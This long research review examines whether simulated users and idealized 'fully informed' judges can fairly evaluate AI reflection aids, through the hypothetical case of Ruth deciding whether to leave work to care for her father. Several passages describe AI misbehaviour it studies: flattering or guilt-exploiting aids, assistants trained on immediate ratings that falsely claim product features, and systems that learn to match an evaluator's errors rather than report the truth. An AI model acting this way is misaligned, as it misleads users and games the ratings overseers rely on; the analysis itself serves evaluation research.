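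Real users were more than twice as likely to push back when the AI disagreed with them as when it didn't. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often either way. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the AI was right. When the AI endorsed a position that another model judged incorrect, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the AI agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong, even though it was supposed to hold that view.

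Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that her savings will last fifteen years, and a flattering aid agrees. The real Ruth would probably keep planning with the wrong figure, but a simulator like Luna, playing Ruth, might correct it. The test would then show less harm from the aid's flattery than the real Ruth would suffer.

Some models did better on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as real users, but the difference in its pushback between challenges and endorsements roughly matched that of real users. It therefore had some dynamic accuracy despite lacking static accuracy, though its figures come from only about 200 conversations. The estimate for Luna is also less certain than the table suggests. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the AI had misread its request, and roughly half of a sample of these messages were disguised insistence. Counting that share as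 pushback would reduce the gap between Luna and real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8.

Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the AI agreed, restored much of that sensitivity. Yet Luna still disputed about half of the challenges judged incorrect, and it may simply have followed the instruction, since the prompt told it to react to the cue Huang was measuring. The data are also limited because the conversations with challenges differed from those with endorsements in topic and length, and models did all the labeling.

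Simulated customers, in contrast, seem to resist too little. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent served these people and 31 simulators. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, according to an automatic check of the final records.

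The simulated customers made the agent's job easier, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". They gave order numbers and other details at once, stayed polite and tried another approach when something went wrong, while people sent short, incomplete messages and sometimes lost patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the human ones, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

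A lower success rate does not make a simulator realistic. Four models trained to imitate users or people produced success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-playing instructions. When they prompted a model with a description of how real customers behave, some features improved, but on 50 tasks its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, and someone whose own flight is at stake might be even less patient.

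Huang's simulator argued too much and Zhou and colleagues' simulators argued too little, so "over-cooperative" doesn't fully describe the problem. A model simulating a chatbot user who has made a factual claim has something to check, while one simulating a customer who wants a refund has a goal to help achieve. Ruth's conversation contains both kinds of material, so a simulated Ruth might correct the aid about the price of care but accept too readily its account of what she owes her father.

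### Evidence in favor of simulated users

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for simulators. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a language model, which differed in whether and how the developers had adapted them to users' preferences. GPT-4o then played a "twin" of each participant, based on the person's demographic details, their own description of their values, and how they said they wanted an AI to behave. Each twin held its own conversations with the four versions and ranked them.

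As a group, the twins ranked the four versions in the same order as the people did, and the two groups' estimated strengths for the versions correlated at 0.98. Twins and people also favored longer, more specific and more sycophantic replies to about the same degree. A developer who only wanted to know which version users would like best could have got the right answer from the twins alone, although four versions are few for such a test.

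Kirk and colleagues also measured how each side of a conversation influenced the other. A more sycophantic reply from the AI tended to make the user's next message slightly more sycophantic, and the slope was the same for people and twins (0.057). Huang cites the study for this kind of similarity. The matching slope is evidence of dynamic accuracy, because the twins' behavior changed by the right amount even though its level was wrong. The twins' messages averaged 3.41 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, while people's averaged 1.18.

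But the twins did not influence the AI as people did. When people became more agreeable, the AI flattered them more in its next reply, whereas it flattered twins less when they did the same. A real conversation could therefore grow more and more flattering on both sides, while the simulated version corrected itself. The twins also failed to reproduce how people responded when the AI tried to build a personal relationship.

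The twins were much less accurate about individuals than about the group. Twins that held their own conversations picked their person's favorite version 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Twins that read the person's real conversations were right 40% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time, which is a fairer standard than 100%. The twins that held their own conversations also ranked the version listed first in the prompt as best in 45% of trials and the version listed last as best in 7%.

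These results are more relevant to reflection aids than the customer service results because participants discussed their values in one conversation and their emotional well-being in another. The twins that held their own conversations predicted rankings somewhat better on both subjects than in open-ended chat, but their messages about well-being were far more alike than people's. The study measured which AI people preferred, not whether any conversation had changed their minds.

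### Misjudging an aid's influence

If a simulated Ruth is persuaded by an argument that wouldn't persuade the real Ruth, the developer will overestimate the aid's influence. A routine question about savings, for example, may appear to have transformed her thinking. If the simulation doesn't change its mind when Ruth would have learned something, a useful aid will look ineffective. Underestimating the aid's influence is more dangerous when the aid is manipulative, because an appeal to guilt that would sway the real Ruth will look harmless if the simulated one ignores it.

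A simulator that exaggerates every change of view by the same factor can still rank reflection aids correctly by their influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informative aid changes real users' views by two points on a ten-point scale and an aid that plays on guilt changes them by one. A simulator that tripled every change would give six and three, which preserves the order, and a developer who knew the factor could divide by three to recover the right sizes. Wali and Tayyab suggest this kind of correction for models that overshoot, using a small human sample to estimate the factor. But a simulator that tripled only the effect of guilt would give two and three, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the guilt-based aid has more influence. In Wali and Tayyab's results, errors varied with the kind of question, so a factor estimated on questions about money might be wrong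 for questions about family.

The sealed monologues reveal a problem closer to evaluative circularity. If a simulated user drifts toward a conclusion while talking to nobody, a developer testing an aid that favors the same conclusion will credit the aid with a change that would have happened without it. An aid from a related model may well favor that conclusion. The developer would see an undecided user talk with the aid and reach a settled view, which is also what successful reflection would look like.

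None of these studies measured a change in someone's personal values. The simulated deliberations concerned public policy and attitudes to political parties, Zhou and colleagues studied customer service, and Huang studied ordinary chatbot conversations. Applying the results to Ruth is therefore an inference. A simulation of her might do better because a developer would have three weeks of her own words, far more than the five attributes behind each Shin-Kori agent. It might do worse because she may change her mind over something no model could predict, such as her father telling her that he would rather have a stranger help him wash.

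The results on identity may be the closest guide to how a simulated Ruth would behave. GPT-5.1's personas went wrong most often on questions about who they were and whom they opposed, and much less often on policy. Ruth's decision is partly about money, but also about whether she is a good daughter. If self-sycophancy extends to family roles, a simulated Ruth who learns that the aid exploited her guilt, and that her father would be content with a paid carer, might still insist on resigning because that fits the model's stereotype of a devoted daughter.

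## Whose values fill the gaps in an idealized user

When Ruth's own words don't settle a question, a model might fall back on a stereotype of the devoted daughter. The values a model uses to fill such gaps are its value prior. How much the prior matters depends on what the developer asks. If the question is how Ruth feels today about leaving her job, three weeks of conversation contain most of the answer. But no record exists of how she would feel after learning all the relevant facts and thinking about them for a year, so more of that answer has to come from the model. The underdetermination argument is that the further the simulated Ruth is from the actual one, the less Ruth's data constrain the verdict and the more the value prior decides it.

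Suppose a model writes Ruth's year of reflection twice, using the same facts. Her savings would last nine years, the illness will probably progress slowly, and her father would accept a paid carer but would rather have her. In one version, she keeps her job because she thinks that she has perhaps ten good years of work left, that a trained carer would be better at lifting and washing him, and that she would be better company in the evenings if she weren't exhausted. In the other, she resigns because she thinks that the firm will find another project manager, but that she and her father may not have many years left when they can talk properly.

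Neither version of Ruth gets a fact wrong or contradicts herself, and both fit what she told the aid. She said she cared about her work and her father, but never how much of one she would give up for the other. An aid that nudged her toward resigning might get a high mark from the second Ruth and a low one from the first. If the aid and the judge come from related models, the judge may well write the version of Ruth who would rate the aid highly.

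A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the model's share of the answer grows. Put Ruth's considered view on a scale where negative numbers favor keeping the job and positive ones favor resigning. Her conversations suggest a value of $y=-2$. The model expects people in her position to end up at $m$ once they have reflected. If the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of her considered view is

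$$\hat v=w\,y+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2+d^2},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the model expects such people to differ, $s$ is the noise in what Ruth said, and $d$ is how far reflection might take her from it. The table uses $\tau=2$ and $s=1$, and compares a model that expects people to favor care ($m=4$) with one that expects them to favor their careers ($m=-4$).

| Which Ruth the model plays | $d$ | Weight on her own words | Care-leaning model | Career-leaning model |
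|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth today | 0 | 80% | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Ruth after a month's thought | 2 | 44% | 1.3 | −3.1 |
| Ruth fully informed, after a year | 4 | 19% | 2.9 | −3.6 |

Both models estimate that Ruth would keep her job today. Their estimates differ for more reflective versions of her, although neither model has received new information about her. Language models do not literally follow this formula, but similar differences should arise whenever someone combines weak evidence about one person with strong expectations about people in general.

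Relying on a prior can be sensible. A doctor who knows little about a patient goes by what usually happens to similar patients. If the model's prior came from people who had thought such a decision through, it would give a reasonable guess about Ruth. But the prior might instead come from the opinions most common in the model's training text, or from what its developers rewarded, and the estimate would look the same.

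The argument is weakest when Ruth has already said what she would do given the new facts. If she told the aid she would resign as soon as her father became frightened of being alone at night, and the developer tells the simulated Ruth that this has happened, her own values determine the answer. But hard decisions tend to involve trade-offs that people have not worked out in advance.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a starker example. A person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that is consistent with the facts but does not follow from them. The converted self then wants the actual person to convert too, even though converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Shemmer suggests that the informed self should give only advice that it could, in principle, justify to the actual person or to someone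 that person has good reason to trust. A developer could apply this standard by requiring a simulated Ruth to defend her verdict in terms the real Ruth accepts. That might exclude a verdict based on values Ruth has never held, but both versions of her year would pass.

Shemmer also finds a gap in Railton's theory, in which the informed self decides what the actual self should want. An informed Ruth may have tastes and ambitions that the actual Ruth lacks, so she needs a standard for adjusting her own wishes to the actual Ruth's situation, and the theory does not supply one. Telling her to be benevolent is circular, because benevolence means promoting Ruth's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A prompt that asks the simulated Ruth what would be best for the real one leaves the same gap, and assumptions about a good life built into the model can fill it.

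### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995) argued that a fully informed adviser is impossible. To compare Ruth's possible lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it. But the lives involve conflicting points of view, and nobody can occupy them all at once.

Living the lives one after another does not help, because each life changes how the next one feels. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his example of first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Similarly, if Ruth has already nursed her father through his last years, she cannot then experience the career life as she would have if she had never left the office, so her verdict may depend on which life came first.

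Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out his objections. Remembering a life among many others may be so unlike living it that the adviser misjudges it, and recovering all those memories at once might drive the adviser mad. Another problem, called "too many voices", is that a person's idealized selves at different times may disagree, and picking one of them seems arbitrary.

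Idealization can also remove whatever made something matter to the person. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Ruth's choice is painful because she has one father and cannot be in two places. An adviser who has lived every version of her life may not feel that pain.

According to Shemmer, Rosati adds that Ruth could reasonably reply that the fully informed person isn't really her, and that becoming fully informed changes people so much it might give them objectionable traits. This worry is more immediate with a simulated Ruth, because a language model with its own tendencies makes the changes.

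The starting point can matter as much as the order. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who, whether she marries or stays single, will prefer the life she didn't choose. If Ruth is like this, she will regret her decision whether she resigns or keeps her job. A simulated Ruth's verdict then depends on which life the developer puts her in before asking.

Careful testing can deal with some order effects. Sobel's 2009 paper describes a good test for finding someone's favorite ice cream, in which the tester cleanses the person's palate between flavors and varies the order. He uses this example to defend idealization against a different criticism, but a developer could borrow the method. One simulated Ruth could learn what her father wants before looking at her accounts, and another could do the reverse. Forgetting is easy to arrange because each run can start without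 memory of the others.

If the verdict changes with the order, the developer learns that the verdict isn't settled. If it stays the same, that might be because Ruth's values are firm or because the model's are, as they seemed to be in the simulated debates on Korean policy.

The philosophical objections have good replies, and Sobel himself still thinks that theories based on informed desires are the most plausible accounts of well-being available. *Against Utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, reviews responses to Sobel and quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape the criticism. Ruth, for example, needs to know what caring for her father would involve, not what every possible life would be like. The post also reports Stephen Campbell's argument that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as ordinary judgments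 often are.

A commenter on the first post questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it, since a heroin addict may think using heroin is a good idea. The commenter suggests judging a person's possible future experiences by her present values. This keeps the simulated Ruth closer to her data, but it can also hold her to values she would have good reason to revise.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* offers a different solution, based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In the parliament, versions of one person who developed from different starting times and along different paths vote and trade with one another. No single version has to live every life, and voting lets them reach a common decision.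 The post argues that this is good enough to estimate a person's values, even if it cannot define them.

A developer could set up a parliament of Ruths, but if one model plays every member, they all share the same value prior. Eighty votes out of a hundred for resigning might only mean that the model writes the care version of her year 80% of the time. Someone also has to choose the members, and the post warns that a random selection could let versions of the person who had gone mad decide the vote.

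A comment on *Against Utilitarianism* suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may have no definite ranking. A judge could then report that Ruth's values leave the question open, instead of choosing for her. It could still assess whether the aid gave her accurate facts and avoided pressuring her. This works only if the model produces both versions. A model with a strong prior might write the same one every time and report a firm answer even though Ruth's values don't settle the question.

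### Conversations that shift people's values

The aid has a value prior too, and there is evidence that conversations with language models can move real people in a common direction even when the models are told not to recommend anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States, 50 per group, to ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), Claude (Sonnet 4.6), Gemini (3 Flash) or a control group.

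Participants read three dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit and wrote advice on each. One person had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third, whose situation was closest to Ruth's, provided most of the care for a disabled sibling and had just signed a lease two hours away. The order of the dilemmas varied.

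Participants had no AI for the first and last dilemmas. For the second, the three AI groups talked with their model until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The model's instructions were to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The control group read a fixed, AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma, on the same screen and with the same label.

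After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people it described. The researchers split its 57 descriptions into three sets so that nobody saw the same one twice. A pilot with 100 other people had found the sets comparable. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, to measure what mattered more or less to that person, then calculated

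$$\text{personal focus}=\frac{4\,\text{OC}+3\,\text{SE}}{7}-\frac{5\,\text{CO}+5\,\text{ST}}{10}.$$

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (values such as achievement), CO is conservation (values such as security and tradition), and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). Each is weighted by the number of questions about it. A positive score means that participants valued personal interests more than social ones.

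| AI | Change in personal focus compared with control | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

All four groups began on the social side of the scale, but after the conversations the three AI groups were on the personal side. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the control group. Participants' unadjusted ratings for concern for others hardly changed, but personal success became relatively more important to them.

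The shift had faded by the end of the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. The differences from the control group were then between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. Roughly a third of the narrowing happened because the control group kept drifting toward personal focus, and the rest because the AI groups moved back. A typical session lasted only 29 minutes, and the study could not determine exactly how long the effect lasted or whether it would build up over three weeks of conversations like Ruth's.

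Participants' ratings of the AI did not significantly predict how much their priorities moved. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but the researchers did not detect their advice becoming more alike. A developer who checked only whether users were satisfied or whether they all reached the same conclusion would have missed the shift in priorities.

The experiment does not isolate what caused the shift. The AI groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma and the control group about nine, so the extra time or actively thinking about the problem may have contributed. Participants also considered other people's dilemmas, and the questionnaire measured stated priorities, not decisions. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects a lean in commercial models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich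 and democratic societies. Earlier research provides evidence of such a lean, but the experiment did not test whether it caused the shift.

Suppose Ruth had a conversation like this and a simulated deliberator with the same lean judged it. She began by giving slightly more weight to her family and ended by giving slightly more to her own career. If the judge's idea of a well-informed Ruth also favors her career, it could score the shift as progress toward her considered view, while a judge with the opposite lean could score it as harm. Both would be treating a change that may not outlast the next task as a sign of what Ruth really wants.

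Rahman and colleagues did not use simulated judges, so this remains a hypothesis. Someone with their data could test it by having simulated deliberators score the 150 conversations, then checking whether conversations scored higher the further the participant's priorities had moved toward personal focus.

In the manipulative version of Ruth's story, the AI pushed her toward caring for her father, but the models in this experiment moved people toward personal ambition. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's value prior favors caring for a parent.

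Rahman and colleagues also warn that a profile of someone's values taken right after an AI conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind. The developer's main evidence about Ruth is the record of her conversations with the aid, so the aid may have influenced even the data meant to keep the simulation close to her. A questionnaire she completed before using the aid would be more independent.

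### How much of the model remains in a persona

A developer who gives the model a detailed persona, hoping to replace its values with the user's, can change its answers without removing their Western lean. In their review of earlier work, Rahman and colleagues report that this lean persists across paraphrases, translations and assigned personas. They also note that models' answers vary with wording, and that the values models express in real use partly mirror the user's own.

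One reason may be that many personas specify very little about values. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 characters, including a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants and a chef looking for ingredients for Mediterranean recipes. The chef's description doesn't indicate whether loyalty matters more to the chef than fairness, so the model has to supply the answer. A prompt in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tells the model to reflect the "experiences, beliefs, and vocabulary" of its character, but the model also has to supply any belief missing from the description.

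A model playing a role can also keep its usual identity. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, which was playing an engineer, whether it was a large language model. It answered that it was both a large language model and an engineer. This is only weak evidence about a simulated Ruth, because it concerns the model's description of itself rather than its values.

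Adding detail can make matters worse if the model writes it. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas. The simplest came from census data on age, sex, race and state. Models then added measurable facts such as income and occupation, followed by subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure preferences. The most detailed personas were free-form descriptions. Using these personas, models answered survey questions and voted in simulated presidential elections.

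When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes for the 2024 election, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. As the model added more material to the personas, the simulated vote moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. The simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 drifted similarly, even though those results were presumably in the training data. On other questions, the more elaborate personas tended to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and the humanities to science and engineering. These questions had no human answers for comparison, so the results show a drift but not the size of the error.

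When a model describes what Ruth learned during a year of reflection, it also adds material of its own, so her simulated views could drift in the same way. But Li, Chen and colleagues did not make their personas wiser or better informed, and had far less information to start from than Ruth's developer has.

None of these experiments compares an ordinary persona with a "more reflective" or "better informed" version of the same person. A direct test could use two copies of one model, one trained to favor careers and the other to favor family care. Researchers would give both copies the records of several hundred people facing choices like Ruth's and have each copy answer as the person today, as the person after long reflection, and as the person after reading a specified set of facts. If the underdetermination argument is right, the two copies should disagree more about the reflective person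 than about the person today, as in the invented example, where the gap grows from 1.6 points to 6.5. If the gap stays about the same, the records constrain the idealized answers more than the argument predicts.

The same researchers could measure how far idealization moves an ordinary model toward its own defaults:

$$\text{pull}=\frac{I-P}{D-P}.$$

Here $P$ is the ordinary persona's answer, $I$ is the idealized persona's, and $D$ is the model's answer with no persona. If $P$ is −2, $I$ is 1, and $D$ is 4, the pull is 0.5, meaning that idealization has moved the answer halfway from $P$ to $D$. This alone wouldn't prove the idealized answer wrong, because real people might move the same way after reading the facts. To check, the researchers would have to give some of the participants the facts too.

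## Hindsight simulation, where a model can partly check itself

Part of Ruth's decision has little to do with her values. How long her savings will last and how much a carer costs are factual questions, and an aid that gets either wrong has advised her badly whatever she cares about. On questions like these, a simulated judge can be useful even when it is closely related to the aid. The best evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the shopping chatbot. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, an evaluator sees the simulated consequences of a decision before giving a rating. They use the ratings to train advisers, but a developer could also use them to test one.

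Hindsight simulation addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people rate replies and the chatbot learns to earn higher ratings. Raters usually give their ratings when the conversation ends, before they know how the advice will turn out. They have to guess, and the conversation has just influenced their guess.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. The assistant's product information shows that the $1,807 and $1,475 sets can, but doesn't specify whether the $953 set can. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that all three can, and the customer buys the $953 set. An assistant trained with hindsight points out the missing information and recommends the $1,475 set.

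A language model that rates advice without learning its outcome can make the same mistake. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a model judge gave the top rank to the advisory system with the worst outcomes, apparently because it rewarded fluent replies that recommended too many interventions. This result comes from one family of judges on one task, and the researchers defined what counted as a good outcome.

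### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two quantities that an evaluator might be estimating. In simplified notation, let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, including what each product can really do. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit the customer can expect in world $s$, given how someone in state of mind $z$ will act. The foresight value is

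$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right],$$

where $b(\cdot\mid z)$ stands for the customer's beliefs about the world. In words, it is the average benefit across the worlds that the customer thinks she might be in. An adviser can raise it by making her beliefs too optimistic.

The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with those of a world model, which here means a language model that predicts what will happen:

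$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\left[EU(s,z)\right].$$

This is the average benefit across the worlds that are likely under the world model's distribution, $P_W$. The customer's state of mind still appears in the formula because good advice should affect what she buys, but her state of mind no longer affects what the product turns out to be.

In the shopping experiment, the simulated customer got advice in two stores and decided whether to buy. It then learned whether any purchase met a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated one store's service above the other's. The assistant then trained on these ratings.

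### The independence argument

The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Then nothing the assistant says can change the outcome the world model predicts for a given purchase, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes about that purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the world model is inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said.

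Suppose, for example, that a paid carer costs $60,000 a year, but the aid gives Ruth a figure of $40,000 and she hires one. A simulated Ruth who rates the aid immediately will be pleased with the price. If she first sees a simulated year, and the world model uses a figure of $50,000, she will find that the bills are higher than the aid led her to expect. The world model's figure is $10,000 too low, but it still exposes the aid's false claim.

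The same example reveals a gap in the argument. An aid that truthfully quoted $60,000 would appear to have overstated the cost, while one that quoted $50,000 would appear correct. The aid cannot change the world model's errors, but it can learn to match them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems that report facts their evaluators cannot observe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, any sufficiently capable and adaptable system will report what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. An aid that shares a model with the simulated world may already make the same mistakes without having to learn them.

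An aid can also benefit from a world model's errors without saying anything false. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, keeping her job would really be worth 6 to Ruth and resigning would be worth 4, but the world model rates resigning at 7 because it underestimates how exhausting care is. An aid will then score higher if it steers her toward resigning, even though it can't change the prediction for either choice.

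The rating step is also vulnerable because the evaluator considers the conversation as well as the outcome, and the independence argument applies only to the outcome. A charming assistant probably can't make up for a customer not getting the 8K resolution they needed, but the tone of the conversation can affect the rating more when the outcome is mixed, such as a year of caring for a parent. Any style preferences that the aid and the judge share can then affect the rating more too.

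Knowing the outcome can also bias the ratings, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it had been. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites evidence of similar shifts in language models. A simulated Ruth who learns that her father fell in March might blame the aid for not predicting it. Simulating many possible years and averaging the ratings would reduce the influence of luck, but an evaluator could still treat each year's events as more predictable than they were.

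### Results with simulated and real customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and produced 11,000 comparisons for each assistant. The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 of these and tested both on 1,200 further scenarios.

The measure of success, called true utility, did not depend on anyone's opinion. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored 1, or less if the customer cared about price and a cheaper product also had it.

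The table shows results for Llama 2 trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the assistant repeatedly writes replies, a model of the customers' preferences scores them, and training adjusts the assistant based on the scores. The researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
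| Hindsight, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Hindsight with full outcome information | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Immediate feedback produced an assistant that customers liked very much but that served them very badly. If every customer had bought something and price had not affected utility, a utility of −0.71 would mean that about 86% of them bought a product without the feature they needed. Hindsight feedback removed most of this harm and raised utility to 0.18, which is only modestly better than buying nothing.

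The third row matters most for circularity. A seven-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes used to train a copy of itself, and true utility rose from −0.71 to 0.12. A model can therefore help correct its own advice when it has to predict what happens after a purchase and its prompt leaves out the sales talk. However, the comparison varied the world model, and the much larger Llama 3.1 appears to have still played the customer and given the feedback.

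It is also unclear how much of the outcome the world model had to predict. The first version of Liang and colleagues' paper, from January 2025, describes the outcome as "ground truth information" supplied by the system, and reports the same utility of 0.18 that a later version attributes to the larger world model. Both descriptions can be true if the world model worked from the product's specifications, in which case the experiment mainly shows the value of checking a claim against a record.

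*Future-as-Label* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that model judges reconsider information the system already had and can pass on their own biases, so it trains models on predictions about real events whose outcomes became known later. By that standard, simulated hindsight adds no new evidence about the world. It does give the evaluator information that the customer lacked. That is enough for judging a television purchase when the specifications are on file, but there is no comparable record of how Ruth's next year will go.

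Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people. Each participant received one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement to meet, and was randomly assigned an assistant trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Both assistants were versions of Llama 3, trained directly on the comparisons instead of with PPO. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

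| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

This is the strongest result in the paper because the assistants had trained only with simulated customers, yet real people made better purchases. People's first ratings of the two assistants hardly differed, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The first version of the paper also reports that the share of scenarios with false claims fell from 80% to 0%.

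The study also had limits. Its 200 participants read replies generated in advance, which covered only ten scenarios for each assistant. They shopped for a requirement the researchers had given them and risked none of their own money. No group used an untrained assistant, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from the benefits of hindsight and how much from the harm done by immediate feedback.

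In an appendix, Liang and colleagues check whether the simulated customer chose as people would. For each of ten scenarios from the training set, they had 30 people visit two stores and pick the one they preferred. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and 95% of its actions, such as buying a product or leaving, matched those of participants.

Perfect agreement on ten scenarios is encouraging, but ten scenarios give only an imprecise estimate of the model's accuracy. A model whose true rate of agreement was 70% would get all ten right about 3% of the time. A majority vote also treats a split of 16 to 14 the same as a unanimous choice, so the result provides little evidence about individuals. The simulated twins in the study by Kirk and colleagues did badly at the individual level, even though they ranked the chatbots correctly as a group. The shopping task was also easier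 to predict, because everyone in a scenario had the same stated requirement.

The effects of training carried over to some other tasks. On a set of tests for false or unsupported statements, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama 3, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. Sycophancy, measured by how far the model's answers shifted when the user's stated preferences changed, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667 after hindsight training. Learning to describe televisions accurately seems to have done little to stop the model from deferring to its user, which is one of the main dangers in a reflection aid.

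Liang and colleagues' paper appeared in the *Findings* of a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026 and reports results on restaurant and course recommendations as well as shopping. A limited search found no independent replication. The closest work, *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), has a model predict the chain of events that might follow from a piece of advice, then uses the prediction as training feedback. It reports better-aligned advice, but it cannot confirm the shopping results because it tests a related method, not the same one.

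*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) shows why the test on real people was important. It trains a recommendation system on the reactions of a simulated user. Over ten rounds, the trained system earned more reward than the systems it was compared with, but the reward came from the same simulator that had trained it. The paper describes the simulator as a useful proxy and "not an oracle".

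Another reason to want a replication is that evidence for a similar claim has been challenged. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined a different paper, which claimed that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people. They concluded that major bugs might explain much of that paper's evidence, and when they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the claim. This doesn't directly cast doubt on the shopping results, but it shows how easily such training experiments can go wrong.

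### When the advice changes what the person wants

The independence argument also assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same. Liang and colleagues use a single set of preferences to add up the benefits of a whole course of events, and they state in the first version of the paper that they treat preferences as constant. This is reasonable in a shop, where someone who needs 8K resolution before talking to the assistant will still need it afterwards, but a reflection aid is supposed to help people reconsider their preferences.

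Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why hindsight does not solve the changed-user problem. Alice asks an AI to help her eat better, but it soothes her worries about her health instead, so she eats badly and feels fine about it. Showing her the outcome before she rates the AI would not help, because she already knows what she eats and no longer minds. Hindsight corrected the shoppers' false beliefs about their purchases, but Alice's approval doesn't depend on a false belief about the outcome.

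Ruth's two conversations are even harder to judge, because she resigns in both. A world model that knows her decision and circumstances, but has not read either conversation, will predict the same range of possible futures for her. Any difference in the ratings must then come from how the evaluator reads the conversations, which the independence argument does not cover. If the evaluator shares the aid's tendency to treat guilt as a sign of love, hindsight gives it no new reason to object.

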